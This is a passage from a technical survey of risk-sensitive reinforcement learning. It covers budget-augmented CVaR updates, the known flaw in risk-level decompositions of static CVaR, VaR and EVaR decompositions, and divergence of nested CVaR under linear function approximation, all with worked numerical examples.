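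Trying a grid of thresholds avoids this problem. Raising the threshold by some amount raises the objective by at most that amount, so the objective at the grid point just below the best threshold is within one grid spacing of the optimum. The search takes little extra computation, because a table with an entry for every budget already contains the solution for every threshold. The same table works for every risk level, since α is used only to compare thresholds.

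### The zero fixed point

Let v(s,z) be minus the smallest expected shortfall that the agent can achieve from state s with budget z. Bäuerle and Ott's update, in Muni and colleagues' notation, is

v(s,z) ← max over a of γ · E[ v(s′, (r + z)/γ) ]

It contains no separate reward term, because rewards only change the budget. If every run ends after a known number of steps, the program fills in the final shortfalls and works backwards, as in the example. An endless run has no final step to start from, so the result depends on the initial estimates.

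If every estimate is zero, the right-hand side is too, so zero is a fixed point. The update shrinks the largest difference between any two bounded tables by a factor of γ, so every bounded starting table converges to zero, the degenerate solution from the first section.

The correct solution is also a fixed point, but it is unbounded, since an agent with a budget of minus a million has a shortfall of about a million. Both fixed points are consistent with Banach's theorem because they are infinitely far apart, and multiplying an infinite distance by γ does not shrink it.

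According to Muni and colleagues, convergence to the correct solution is guaranteed only within a narrow class of functions. Functions in this class never decrease as z rises, change no faster than z, and equal z plus a constant when z is negative. One example is min(0, z), the shortfall if no more rewards arrive. After k updates from this starting point, the estimate is the correct shortfall for the first k rewards, and the rewards left out matter less as k grows.

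It is easy to leave this class by accident. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent has a budget of −5, and no reward ever arrives, so the correct value is −5. The program starts from min(0, z) but cuts off all values below −100. The estimate is exactly −5 for the first 28 updates, then rises to −4.7 at the next update and −0.5 at the fiftieth, and continues towards zero. Running the program for longer therefore hides the risk. Any table with a finite range of budgets has the same problem.

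### A reward at every step

The contraction argument also shows how to repair the update. It works for any two functions that are a finite distance apart, even if both are unbounded. So the program can start from min(0, z) plus any bounded error and still reach the correct solution. Muni and colleagues' method stores only the bounded part:

w(s,z) = v(s,z) − min(0, z)

To find the update for w, we substitute v = w + min(0, z) on both sides of the old one. The next budget contributes γ · min(0, (r + z)/γ), which is simply min(0, r + z). This gives

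w(s,z) ← max over a of E[ min(0, r + z) − min(0, z) + γ w(s′, (r + z)/γ) ]

The first two terms now act as a reward at every step, equal to the change in the agent's shortfall. The full reward r counts if the agent is far below its threshold, and none of it counts if the agent is far above. In between, only the part of the reward below the threshold counts.

Muni and colleagues work through a run with γ = ½, a starting budget of 0, and rewards of 1, −3, 1 and then 0 at every later step. The budget goes from 0 to 2, then −2, −2 and −4, and doubles at every step after that. The new rewards are 0, −1, 1 and then 0, and their discounted sum is −¼, which is correct because the return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 and the threshold is 0. Under the original update, the agent receives no reward signal during this run.

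The new update is a contraction with factor γ, by the same proof as for average return. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, w never exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), so the correct solution is bounded and every bounded starting table converges to it. The new update therefore converges in the stop-or-continue problem, where the CVaR-greedy update cycles forever. With the best threshold, the resulting policy has a static CVaR of at least −9.75, because continuing once and then stopping is one of the available plans.

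The program can also limit the budget to the range from −r_max/(1 − γ) to r_max/(1 − γ). Below this range, the agent cannot reach its threshold, so it maximises the ordinary average. Every action is equally good above the range, because the agent will reach the threshold whatever it does.

### Rounding the budget

The budget can still take any value in that range, so the program must round it to a grid. Muni and colleagues analyse rounding for rewards that are never positive. In an endless run, an engineer can meet this condition by subtracting the same constant from every reward, which does not change which policy is best. When rewards are never positive, w never decreases as the budget rises, so rounding the budget down at every step gives a value no higher than the true one, and rounding up gives a value no lower.

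Both rounded updates are contractions with factor γ. If the grid spacing is Δ, each step adds an error of at most γΔ, and these errors sum to at most γΔ/(1 − γ). The threshold formula then divides by α, so the error in the best CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the error bound is 180Δ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible loss, requires about 3,600 budget levels per state. At γ = 0.99, the same relative accuracy requires about 39,600 levels per state.

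Rounding down also guarantees, as Muni and colleagues prove, that the resulting policy's true static CVaR is at least as high as the reported number. The evaluation gap is therefore never positive, and an engineer who requires a CVaR above −10 can rely on a reported −9.

However, the proof assumes that the updates have converged. If the program starts from zero and rewards are never positive, the estimates approach their limit from above, so stopping early can still make the policy look safer than it is. Starting from −r_max/(1 − γ) avoids this because the estimates then rise towards the limit.

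An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can learn w from experience. Lim and Malik worried that it would have to experience each transition many times under different thresholds. Muni and colleagues avoid this problem because the budget follows a known rule, so one observed transition can update the entries for every budget on the grid. They prove that the estimates converge to the rounded solution with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

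Muni and colleagues also compare their update with two others from 2026. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz's update learns return distributions for static risk measures but, like Bäuerle and Ott's, gives the agent no reward signal along the way. Kim and Min's update learns the probability of ending in the tail and the value in the tail as two separate functions, and applies only to runs with a fixed number of steps.

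### Return distributions with a budget

Ávila Pires and colleagues add the same budget, which they call stock, to distributional reinforcement learning. Their program stores a return distribution for every combination of state, budget and action. It picks the action with the highest average of f(z + Z), where z is the budget, Z is the future return and f is a function the engineer chooses. For CVaR, f(x) = min(0, x).

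CVaR fails the condition of indifference to mixtures, but the average of a function always satisfies it. The expected shortfall is such an average, and it also meets the other conditions. After n updates, its error is at most γⁿ times the largest W₁ distance between the initial distributions and those of any policy.

This version avoids the zero fixed point without a separate fix. If the program starts by assuming that all future returns are 0, it computes min(0, z), which is a correct starting point for Bäuerle and Ott's update. Starting from any other distributions with bounded averages changes this value by only a bounded amount.

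The choice of f determines where the method has a guarantee:

| Objective | Endless runs, discounted | Limited number of steps, discounted | Limited number of steps, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, expected shortfall, or expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding a target, or expected squared distance from it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding a target by a fixed margin | No | No | Yes |

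Maximising the probability of exceeding a target can fail badly when a run can continue for ever. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example where the agent maximises the probability of a return above 0, and can either take a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait. Waiting once and then taking the reward also succeeds with certainty, so the two actions tie even when the estimates are correct. If the program breaks the tie in favour of waiting, the agent waits for ever and never succeeds, but the reported probability of success stays at 1.

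For static CVaR, storing distributions does not solve any problems that the budget method can't. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general formula for converting objectives of this kind into per-step rewards, and setting f(x) = min(0, x) gives exactly Muni and colleagues' reward. When the number of steps is limited, though, distributional updates can optimise some objectives that no such reward can express, such as one that accepts a policy only if its return is certain not to be negative.

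One of their bounds seems too optimistic. It implies that if a policy's expected shortfall is within ε of the best, its CVaR is within 4ε of the best at any risk level. For example, one policy might always return 0 while another returns −1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Their expected shortfalls never differ by more than 0.01, but their CVaRs at α = 0.05 differ by 0.2. The bound needs the factor 1/α that appears in Muni and colleagues' result.

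*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) adds the time step to the state as well. For runs with a known number of steps, this covers measures such as entropic risk, for which discounting changes the degree of caution. It also allows other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + t). The discount factor from one step to the next then rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 nine steps later. In an endless run the factor approaches 1, so the contraction argument no longer works. Moghimi and colleagues instead follow the risk-sensitive plan up to a chosen time, then switch to a risk-neutral policy, and they bound the resulting loss.

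### Leaving the budget out of the table

Lim and Malik try to use a threshold without the larger table. They store one return distribution for each original state and action, and use the threshold only to choose between actions. In each update, the program assigns a threshold to the current state, adjusts it for the observed reward, and picks the next action whose return has the smallest expected shortfall below the adjusted threshold.

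Tracking the reward collected so far corrects the error in Zhou and colleagues' problem, where the agent twice chooses between a certain −5 and a gamble for 100 or −10. At α = 0.1, the best starting threshold is 90. If the agent loses 10 on the first gamble, the threshold rises to 100. The gamble then falls short of the threshold by 11 on average and the certain −5 falls short by 105, so the agent gambles again. If the agent wins 100 instead, the threshold drops to −10, and neither action can fall below that. Whichever action it then takes, the static CVaR is 79, which is the best possible.

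Lim and Malik prove that the return distribution of the best policy is a fixed point of their update, but only under strong conditions. The best policy must be unique and memoryless, and its actions must be right for the thresholds assigned to the states. The program cannot check this in advance because it hasn't yet found the best policy. Whether the updates converge from other starting estimates is an open question.

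In tests on simple problems, they found that the update converged and sometimes found the best policy when that policy depended on past rewards. The two-step problem shows how this is possible. The choice at C is the last one, so each action's return distribution there is the same for every budget, and only the choice between the actions changes. If another choice followed, an action's return distribution at C could depend on the budget, and one stored distribution could not represent the returns for different budgets.

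Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, Trajectory Q-Learning, stores the history instead. For each history and action, it learns the distribution of the whole run's return, including rewards from before the current step. It then picks the action whose return has the highest CVaR. The same method works for other distortion risk measures.

For a fixed policy, they prove that the update is a contraction with factor γ. They also prove that a greedy step from a fully evaluated policy never produces a worse one, so policy iteration works again. For value iteration, which changes the policy at every update, they show only that the update does not increase the difference between two estimates. This does not guarantee convergence, since the update V ← 1 − V has the same property and can alternate between two values forever.

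Zhou and colleagues' histories contain states and actions but not the rewards the agent received. Because each action in their setting also leads to one known next state, a policy without random choices is a fixed sequence of actions. In the two-step problem, the agent must therefore make the same choice at C whether it received 0 or 3. Its best policy is to always flip the coin, which gives a CVaR of 2.33 instead of 2.67. Trajectory Q-Learning finds the best policy in Zhou and colleagues' example because gambling twice is best there whatever reward the first gamble gives.

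### The price of an exact solution

A full history soon becomes too large to store. With four actions, there are about a million action sequences of length ten. In their continuous control task, Zhou and colleagues keep only the last ten steps, so a large loss before that no longer affects the agent's choices. A budget summarises the whole past in one number, but it still makes the table thousands of times larger. A neural network could take the budget as an extra input without a grid, but Muni and colleagues' convergence proofs and error bounds for learning cover only tables.

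The agent also has to track its budget after training, which requires an accurate record of its rewards. If a sensor in the two-step problem recorded every first reward as 0, the agent would always flip the coin and its CVaR would drop from 2.67 to 2.33. This could be serious when rewards come from a simulator that measures harms the deployed system can't observe.

The policy is also harder to test, because its action in a given state depends on what happened before. An engineer who tests the agent only at the start of a run may never see how it acts after a large loss. It may then take risks it would otherwise avoid, because an agent that can no longer reach its threshold maximises the plain average. If the agent is certain to finish above the threshold, its objective ranks all actions equally, so it may waste reward unless the engineer adds a rule, such as choosing the tied action with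 the highest average.

Discounting pushes the agent towards these two extremes. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discounted total of future rewards must lie between −10 and 10. A budget of −1 falls below −10 after 22 steps without reward, and from then on the agent is risk-neutral. An engineer who wants the agent to stay cautious needs a discount factor close to 1, which also requires a much finer grid. *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022) studies a different extra state, the current tail risk level, which stays between 0 and 1.

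## Tracking a risk level instead

The range of the budget in the previous section depends on the size of the rewards, so a program may need thousands of budget levels per state. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed a more compact method that adds a risk level between 0 and 1 to the state instead of a budget. Their update is a contraction, but its limit can be higher than the CVaR of any policy, although researchers generally accepted for years that it was the best static CVaR.

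### How the tail divides between branches

The method starts from the dual form of CVaR, the lowest average an adversary can produce by reweighting outcomes. Under nested CVaR, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step. Under static CVaR, the adversary can change the probabilities at every step, depending on what has happened so far, but the product of the factors along any run can be at most 1/α. At α = 0.05, an adversary who has already made a run ten times as likely can at most double its probability after that. Chow and colleagues conclude that a policy with a good static CVaR is robust to errors in the transition probabilities, as long as the errors stay within this overall limit.

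Pflug and Pichler's decomposition theorem uses the same idea to calculate static CVaR one step at a time:

CVaR at α = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) · (CVaR at level αξ(s′) from s′)

Here ξ(s′) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of next state s′. Each factor lies between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. The risk level changes from α to αξ(s′), the share of runs through s′ that are among the worst fraction α of all runs.

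In an earlier example, the agent reaches state A or B with equal probability. A loses 10 with probability 0.02, and B always loses 3. At α = 0.05, the tail consists of the 1% of runs that lose 10 and another 4% that pass through B. Each state gets half the runs, so the risk level is 0.02 at A and 0.08 at B, and the CVaRs at those levels are −10 and −3. The adversary sends the agent to A with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8, which gives an average of −4.4, the correct static CVaR. Nested CVaR keeps the level at 0.05 in both states and gives −4.

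### Value iteration over risk levels

Chow and colleagues turn this formula into an update that also searches for the best policy. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards the update is

V(s,y) ← max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ P(s′|s,a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }

The entry V(s,y) is supposed to be the best possible CVaR at level y from state s. The agent starts at level α and picks the action with the best value. After each step, it multiplies its risk level by the adversary's factor for the state it has reached.

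The update is a contraction with factor γ, by nearly the same proof as for average return. For a fixed action and fixed factors, the weights P(s′|s,a)ξ(s′) sum to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of table entries. Taking the minimum over factors preserves the contraction bound, as does taking the maximum over actions. The update therefore converges to a single bounded fixed point.

A single table covers every starting α. A computer can store only finitely many levels, so Chow and colleagues interpolate between them. They interpolate y·V(s,y) instead of V(s,y), because y times the CVaR at level y is piecewise linear in y when there are finitely many outcomes. The interpolated update is also a contraction with factor γ.

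They tested the method on a map with 3,312 states and 80 obstacles, using 21 risk levels. After training, they moved some of the obstacles to simulate errors in the map. The policy for α = 0.11 failed in 5 of 400 runs, while a risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120. On successful runs, the cautious policy's cost was only about 4 per cent higher. The method can therefore produce a useful cautious policy, but comparing it with a risk-neutral policy doesn't show whether a better cautious policy exists or whether the reported CVaR is correct.

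### A reported 4 and a true 0

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refutes the claim that the method is optimal. Its counterexample has a single decision, with α = 0.5. The run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action that yields 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

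If the agent plays safe, half of all runs return 0 and half return 10, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the returns are −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3, and

CVaR = (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14

Choosing at random between the two actions doesn't help, because the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than that of its better component. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0.

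Let ζ be the probability the adversary assigns to state 1. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double a probability of 0.5, so ζ can be anything from 0 to 1. The risk level at state 1 is 0.5 × ζ/0.5 = ζ.

With the safe action, the adversary's average is 10(1 − ζ), or 10 − 10ζ. With the gamble, the tail at state 1 contains only losses if ζ is at most 0.4, and the average is −50ζ + 10(1 − ζ), or 10 − 60ζ. If ζ is larger, the tail also includes some wins. State 1 then contributes 0.4 × (−50) + (ζ − 0.4) × 100, and adding the same 10(1 − ζ) gives 90ζ − 50. The value of the gamble is therefore max{10 − 60ζ, 90ζ − 50}.

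| Adversary's ζ | Safe action | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest over all ζ | 0 | −14 | 4 |

The correct calculation finds the lowest value for each action and then picks the better action, which gives 0. The update picks the better action for each ζ and then finds the lowest result, which gives 4. In general,

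max over policies of (min over ζ) ≤ min over ζ of (max over policies)

and the two sides need not be equal. Chow and colleagues' proof treats them as equal in its induction step, where it moves the choice of the later policy from inside the adversary's optimisation to outside it.

The order matters because whoever chooses second can respond to the other's choice. In reality, the agent commits to a policy and CVaR then averages that policy's worst runs. If the agent plays safe, the worst half of the runs are those through state 1, so the adversary should choose ζ = 1. In the update, the adversary chooses first. If it chose ζ = 1, the agent would respond with the gamble, which averages 40, so it chooses ζ = 0.6, where both actions give 4.

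At that risk level the two actions tie, so the agent's choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. The reported CVaR is 4, which no policy achieves. If the agent plays safe, its policy is the best one, but the reported CVaR is too high by 4. If it gambles, the true CVaR is −14 and the evaluation gap is 18.

A finer grid of risk levels cannot remove the error. The calculation above allowed every ζ between 0 and 1, so the result of 4 contains no rounding error. A coarse grid makes the result worse. With only levels 0 and 1, interpolation gives 10. Adding 0.5 lowers this to 5, adding 0.6 lowers it to 4, and further levels change nothing. Chow and colleagues call the interpolated value a conservative estimate, but their inequality puts the estimated cost at or below the optimal cost, which makes the estimate optimistic.

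### Policies that read the risk level

The decomposition theorem is correct. Hau and colleagues give a new proof that it holds for a policy fixed in advance, and suggest that this is why earlier researchers missed the error in using it to search for the best policy. When the adversary changes the risk level at a state, the agent's action there may also change, but only if the policy depends on the risk level.

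Godbout and Durand make this precise with three conditions on the risk levels along each run. First, the level must start at α and end at α times the factor that static CVaR assigns to the whole run. Second, the adversary's new probabilities must sum to 1 at every step. Third, at every state, the policy's action at the assigned level must match the action the agent actually takes. They prove that the reported value equals the true CVaR if and only if some worst-case set of run factors allows all three conditions to hold at once. A memoryless policy meets the third condition at any level, so its reported value is always correct.

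They apply this test to a second problem from Hau and colleagues. The run again starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, but state 2 now gives a reward of 200 and state 1 has three actions.

| Action in state 1 | Reward | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | −600 (0.25) or 600 (0.75) | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
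| Small gamble | −100 (0.5) or 400 (0.5) | −100 | 50 | 100 |

At α = 0.5, the small gamble is best. But the update produces a policy that plays safe in state 1 at risk levels up to 0.5 and takes the large gamble at higher levels. The adversary's best response is to leave the starting probabilities unchanged, so the agent reaches state 1 at level 0.5 and plays safe. The reported CVaR is ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100, while the true CVaR is 0.

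The three conditions conflict at state 1. Since the agent takes the safe action, the worst half of its runs are exactly those that pass through state 1. All of these runs belong in the tail, so the risk level at state 1 should be 1. But at level 1 the policy takes the large gamble instead of the safe action. The adversary therefore can't put the whole tail in state 1 without changing the action that made those runs bad.

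This also explains why the reported value is never below the policy's true CVaR. Multiplying the adversary's factors across the steps of a run gives a factor for the whole run, which is at most the limit of 1/α. The reported value is therefore the policy's average return under one permitted reweighting of its runs. The true CVaR is the lowest average over all permitted reweightings, so it can't exceed the reported value.

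Searching for the highest reported value makes this problem worse, because it favours policies with inflated values. Godbout and Durand construct another policy for the same decision problem, which takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe option below. This policy is the best one at α = 0.5, and its reported value of 50 is correct. The program rejects it for a policy with a reported value of 100 and an actual value of 0.

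The loss has no upper limit. If the large gamble paid −6,000 or 6,000, the program would still report 100. The large gamble and the safe action tie at level 0.5, and if the program chose the gamble, the true CVaR would be −1,350. Hau and colleagues note that such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

### No single policy for every risk level

The method was attractive partly because a single policy, using the state and current risk level, might be optimal for every starting α. Godbout and Durand use the three-action problem to prove that, in general, no algorithm can produce such a policy.

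At α = 0.25, the agent should play safe. The tail consists of half of the runs through state 1, so the risk level at state 1 is 0.5. At α = 0.5, the agent should take the small gamble. The gamble's losses make up half of the runs through state 1, and the rest of the tail comes from state 2, so the level at state 1 is also 0.5. At α = 0.75, the agent should take the large gamble. The tail contains the gamble's losses, all the runs through state 2, and enough of its wins to bring the level at state 1 to 0.5. A policy whose only inputs are the state and the risk level would need to choose three different actions for the same input.

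Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level. They also list covering every risk level as an advantage over the budget method, but this comparison seems unfair because one budget table also works for every α.

It is not known whether every history-dependent policy has a risk-level version without an evaluation gap. The only known way to detect a gap is to work out the worst-case factors for whole runs, which amounts to computing the static CVaR separately. An engineer who does that can use the resulting value instead of the reported one.

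### What an optimistic value can still prove

The inequality between the two orders of choice holds at every step of a longer run, so the limit of the exact update is at least as high as the best static CVaR any policy can achieve. Interpolation can only raise this limit.

Because the converged value is an upper bound on the best achievable CVaR, it can be used to rule systems out but not to approve them. If a hospital requires a CVaR above −10 and the converged value is −12, no policy can meet the requirement, and the hospital can stop searching. The budget method with rounding down gives a lower bound, so a program could use both methods to bracket the best achievable CVaR.

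### Why the same idea works for VaR

A return has a VaR of at least z if it falls below z in at most a share α of runs. We can treat α as an allowance of failures and divide it between the next states. If state s′ receives the allowance y(s′), then

VaR at α = max over y of min over s′ of (VaR at level y(s′) from s′), where Σ P(s′) y(s′) ≤ α

Here, whoever divides the allowance also wants a higher value, so there is no adversary. Finding the best policy means maximising over both policies and allowances, and the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter. The remaining minimum, over next states, causes no trouble because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. Hau and colleagues prove that the method is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps.

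We can check this on their first problem, with α = 0.25. The gamble in state 1 loses with probability 0.4. Giving state 1 an allowance of 0.4 uses 0.2 of the total, since half of the runs start there. The gamble's VaR at level 0.4 is then 100 and state 2 pays 10, so the reported VaR is 10. This is correct, because if the agent gambles, the return falls below 10 in only 20 per cent of runs. Playing safe would give a VaR of 0.

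The quantile curves of the actions also show the difference. VaR depends on only one point on a curve, so the agent can get the best value at any level by choosing the action whose curve is highest there. CVaR depends on the whole lower part of a curve. The table of best values may combine that part from several actions' curves, but the agent has to choose one action.

Even the VaR method needed a correction. There is more than one α-quantile when exactly a share α of the probability lies below a gap between two outcomes. For a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, any number from 0 to 1 is a valid 0.5-quantile. Li, Zhong and Brandeau said their 2022 method optimised the lowest such value, but Hau and colleagues found that its equations applied to the highest. Optimising the lowest requires the total allowance to be strictly less than α.

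The formula above also requires known transition probabilities. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024) remove this requirement in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*. Their update draws the next state's risk level uniformly between 0 and 1, and takes the α-quantile of the reward plus the discounted best value at that level. For a fixed policy, reading a quantile curve at uniformly random levels reproduces the whole return distribution. They prove that the best values are also correct when the agent chooses its actions, and that a sample-based version converges.

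### EVaR fails even for a fixed policy

Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, is related to CVaR but more cautious. Like CVaR, it is the lowest average an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities, but here the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones can be at most −log α. Ni and Lai published a risk-level decomposition for EVaR in 2022. Hau and colleagues show that this decomposition can give the wrong value even when there is only one action.

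In their example, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability and α = 0.75. The adversary can raise the probability of 0 from 0.5 to about 0.86 before reaching the KL limit, so the true EVaR is about 0.14. In the decomposition, the risk level at each next state is α times the factor by which the adversary multiplies that state's probability, and it cannot exceed 1. Every factor is therefore at most 1/α, or 1.33, but reaching 0.86 requires a factor of 1.72. The probability of 0 can rise only to 0.67, so the reported value is 0.33.

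Hau and colleagues prove that this error is also always optimistic. They derive a correct decomposition for evaluating a fixed policy, in which the next risk levels are separate variables with their own share of the KL limit. But using it to search for the best policy involves the same invalid swap of maximum and minimum as with CVaR.

### Published methods affected

Hau and colleagues say that their CVaR counterexample contradicts the optimality claims of Chow and colleagues' original method and of Stanko and Macek's faster 2019 version. The counterexample also affects Ding and Feinberg's work from 2022 and 2023, and a 2021 extension by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes to agents that are uncertain about their environment. Two affected papers from 2019 concern physical safety. Chapman and colleagues used the method to analyse whether a system stays within safe limits, and Jin and colleagues used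 it to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers.

The error can enter a safety argument. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) uses value iteration over risk levels and presents a theorem that the result equals the optimal CVaR for runs of a fixed length. Hau and colleagues' counterexample has a fixed length of one step, so it casts doubt on that theorem too. A system that relies on such a value may still behave well, as Chow and colleagues' agent did on its map, but the value doesn't prove that the system's tail risk is acceptable. Methods that track a budget instead are unaffected, because they never swap the order of a maximum over policies and a minimum over an adversary's choices.

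## Function approximation and gradient-based improvement

The convergence proofs so far assume a table with a separate entry for every state. A robot that steers by camera has too many possible states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning stores its estimates in a neural network. Changing the network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, which can make the nested CVaR update diverge, even though the update is a contraction in a table. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly and don't need this update, but they use many more runs and can stop at a policy far from the best.

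### Updating, then fitting

The simplest case is a linear model, which describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum, w·φ(s). Only the weights w change during training. Each update computes a target for every state, as it would with a table, and then finds the weights that best fit these targets by least squares, counting each state in proportion to how often it appears in the data. This fitting step is a projection, like fitting a distribution to fixed atoms.

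The two steps together are a contraction if the update shrinks some distance between estimates and the projection never increases that distance. The Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between two tables of estimates, but the least-squares projection can increase it. Suppose two equally common states have features 1 and 2, and two sets of targets differ by 1 in both states. The fitted weights differ by (1 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.6, so the fitted values differ by 0.6 and 1.2. At γ = 0.9, the update reduces a difference of 1 to 0.9, and the projection then raises it to 1.08.

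Least squares never increases the root-mean-square difference between two value tables, weighting each state by its frequency in the data. For average return, the Bellman update shrinks this difference if the data are on-policy, meaning they come from the policy being evaluated. Let h(s) be the difference between the tables in state s. The update replaces h(s) with γ times the average of h over the next states, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. In on-policy data, next states have the same long-run frequencies as current states, so the root-mean-square difference falls to at most γ times its previous value. In off-policy data, which come from a different policy, the frequencies no longer match and the estimates can diverge.

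Some models avoid the problem. If every estimate is a weighted average of the values at a few reference states, as in interpolation on a grid, fitting cannot increase the largest difference either. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013) point out in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the combined update a contraction whatever data the program uses. Neural networks lack this property. Their features also change during training, so proofs for linear models do not cover them.

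### The condition for nested CVaR

Nested CVaR is the average return against an adversary who can multiply the probability of each next state by up to 1/α. If two tables differ by h(s), their CVaRs differ by an average of h under some permitted choice of the changed probabilities. The square of that average is at most the average of h² under the same changed probabilities, which is at most 1/α times the average of h² under the true ones. With on-policy data, the root-mean-square difference after one update is therefore at most

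γ/√α

times the difference before it. This factor is below 1 only if α is greater than γ². At γ = 0.9, α must be above 0.81, and at γ = 0.99 it must be above 0.98, which leaves almost no caution. For α = 0.05, the discount factor would have to be below 0.22, so that a reward two steps away would count for less than a twentieth of an immediate one.

The proof follows Köse and Ruszczyński (2021), *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures*. They cover all coherent risk measures and write the factor as γ√(1 + κ), where κ is the largest relative change the adversary can make to any probability. For CVaR with α above 0.5, κ can be larger than 1/α − 1, because the adversary can remove an outcome, which is a relative change of 1. But their proof only needs a limit on increases, so 1/α can replace 1 + κ. An earlier, stricter condition by Tamar, Xu and Mannor would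 require α to be greater than γ.

Tamar, Xu and Mannor also show that the condition need not cover transitions that end the run, because the value of a finished run is known and needs no approximation. Suppose the only chance event at each step is a failure with probability ε that ends the run. The adversary can make the failure certain without harming convergence, and can raise the probability of continuing only from 1 − ε to 1. Their factor is then γ/(1 − ε), which is below 1 for any α as long as ε is less than 1 − γ. Nested CVaR is therefore easier to approximate when a catastrophe ends the run than when the run continues afterward.

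### Divergence with on-policy data

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it does not prove that the estimates diverge, but a small example shows that they can. States 1 and 2 have features 1 and 2, so a single weight w gives them estimated values of w and 2w. All rewards are zero. From either state, the next state is state 2 with probability 0.05 and state 1 otherwise. Here α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The correct value of both states is 0, which the model can represent exactly with w = 0.

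If w is negative, state 2 looks worse than state 1. The worst 5 per cent of next states are then all state 2, so the CVaR of the next value is 2w and both states have a target of 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. State 1 makes up 95 per cent of the on-policy data and state 2 the other 5 per cent, so least squares gives

new w = 1.8w × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / (0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 2²) = 1.64w

The risk-neutral update uses the average next value, 1.05w, in place of 2w, and multiplies the weight by 0.86.

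| Updates | Weight with nested CVaR | Weight with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.64 | −0.86 |
| 2 | −2.70 | −0.74 |
| 5 | −12.0 | −0.48 |
| 10 | −144 | −0.23 |

Positive weights shrink, because state 1 is then the worse state and the CVaR of the next value is only w. But any negative error, however small, grows without limit. Smaller learning steps only slow this growth. If the program moves the weight 1 per cent of the way to its new value at each update, the error still doubles about every 108 updates. In this example, negative errors shrink only once α is above 0.23, well below the 0.81 that the general condition requires.

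The data are on-policy, but the risk measure makes them behave like off-policy data. The target is computed as if the next state were always state 2, but state 2 counts for only 5 per cent of the fit. If state 2 made up all the data, each update would multiply a negative weight by 0.9, so the error would shrink towards zero. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) calls such problems "off-transition-kernel", because the program estimates values under one set of transition probabilities from samples of another. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) makes the same point and adds that it is unclear which state frequencies would make the combined update a contraction. The adversary's choices depend on the current estimates, so the frequencies needed can change during training.

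In this example, the values drift towards excess pessimism. They fall without limit for a system that never loses anything, which an engineer would probably notice. With other rewards, the same model can settle on values that are far too high. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 8 and state 2 gives −2. The correct nested values are −10 and −20, which the model can again represent exactly, with w = −10. But if training starts from w = 0, the first fit gives w = 6.4. State 2 now looks better than state 1, so the risk measure excludes it, and the weight converges to 36.1. The program reports values of 36 and 72, which ranks the state with the lower reward higher, and nothing in the training curve would reveal the error.

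*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* replaces repeated fitting with gradient descent on the projected error, the mismatch between the current estimates and the fitted targets. This can prevent divergence, but it doesn't resolve the last example, where the projected error is zero at both w = −10 and w = 36.1. Tamar, Xu and Mannor chose not to pursue methods that converge without a contraction because they thought little could be said about the solutions those methods find.

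The budget method fares better because, once the threshold is fixed, its update takes an ordinary average with an adjusted reward, and no adversary changes the probabilities. For a fixed policy with on-policy data, the argument for average return therefore applies to a linear model whose features depend on both the state and the budget. The data must also contain budgets as often as the policy produces them. Updating every budget from a single observed transition violates this condition.

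### Critics with convergence proofs

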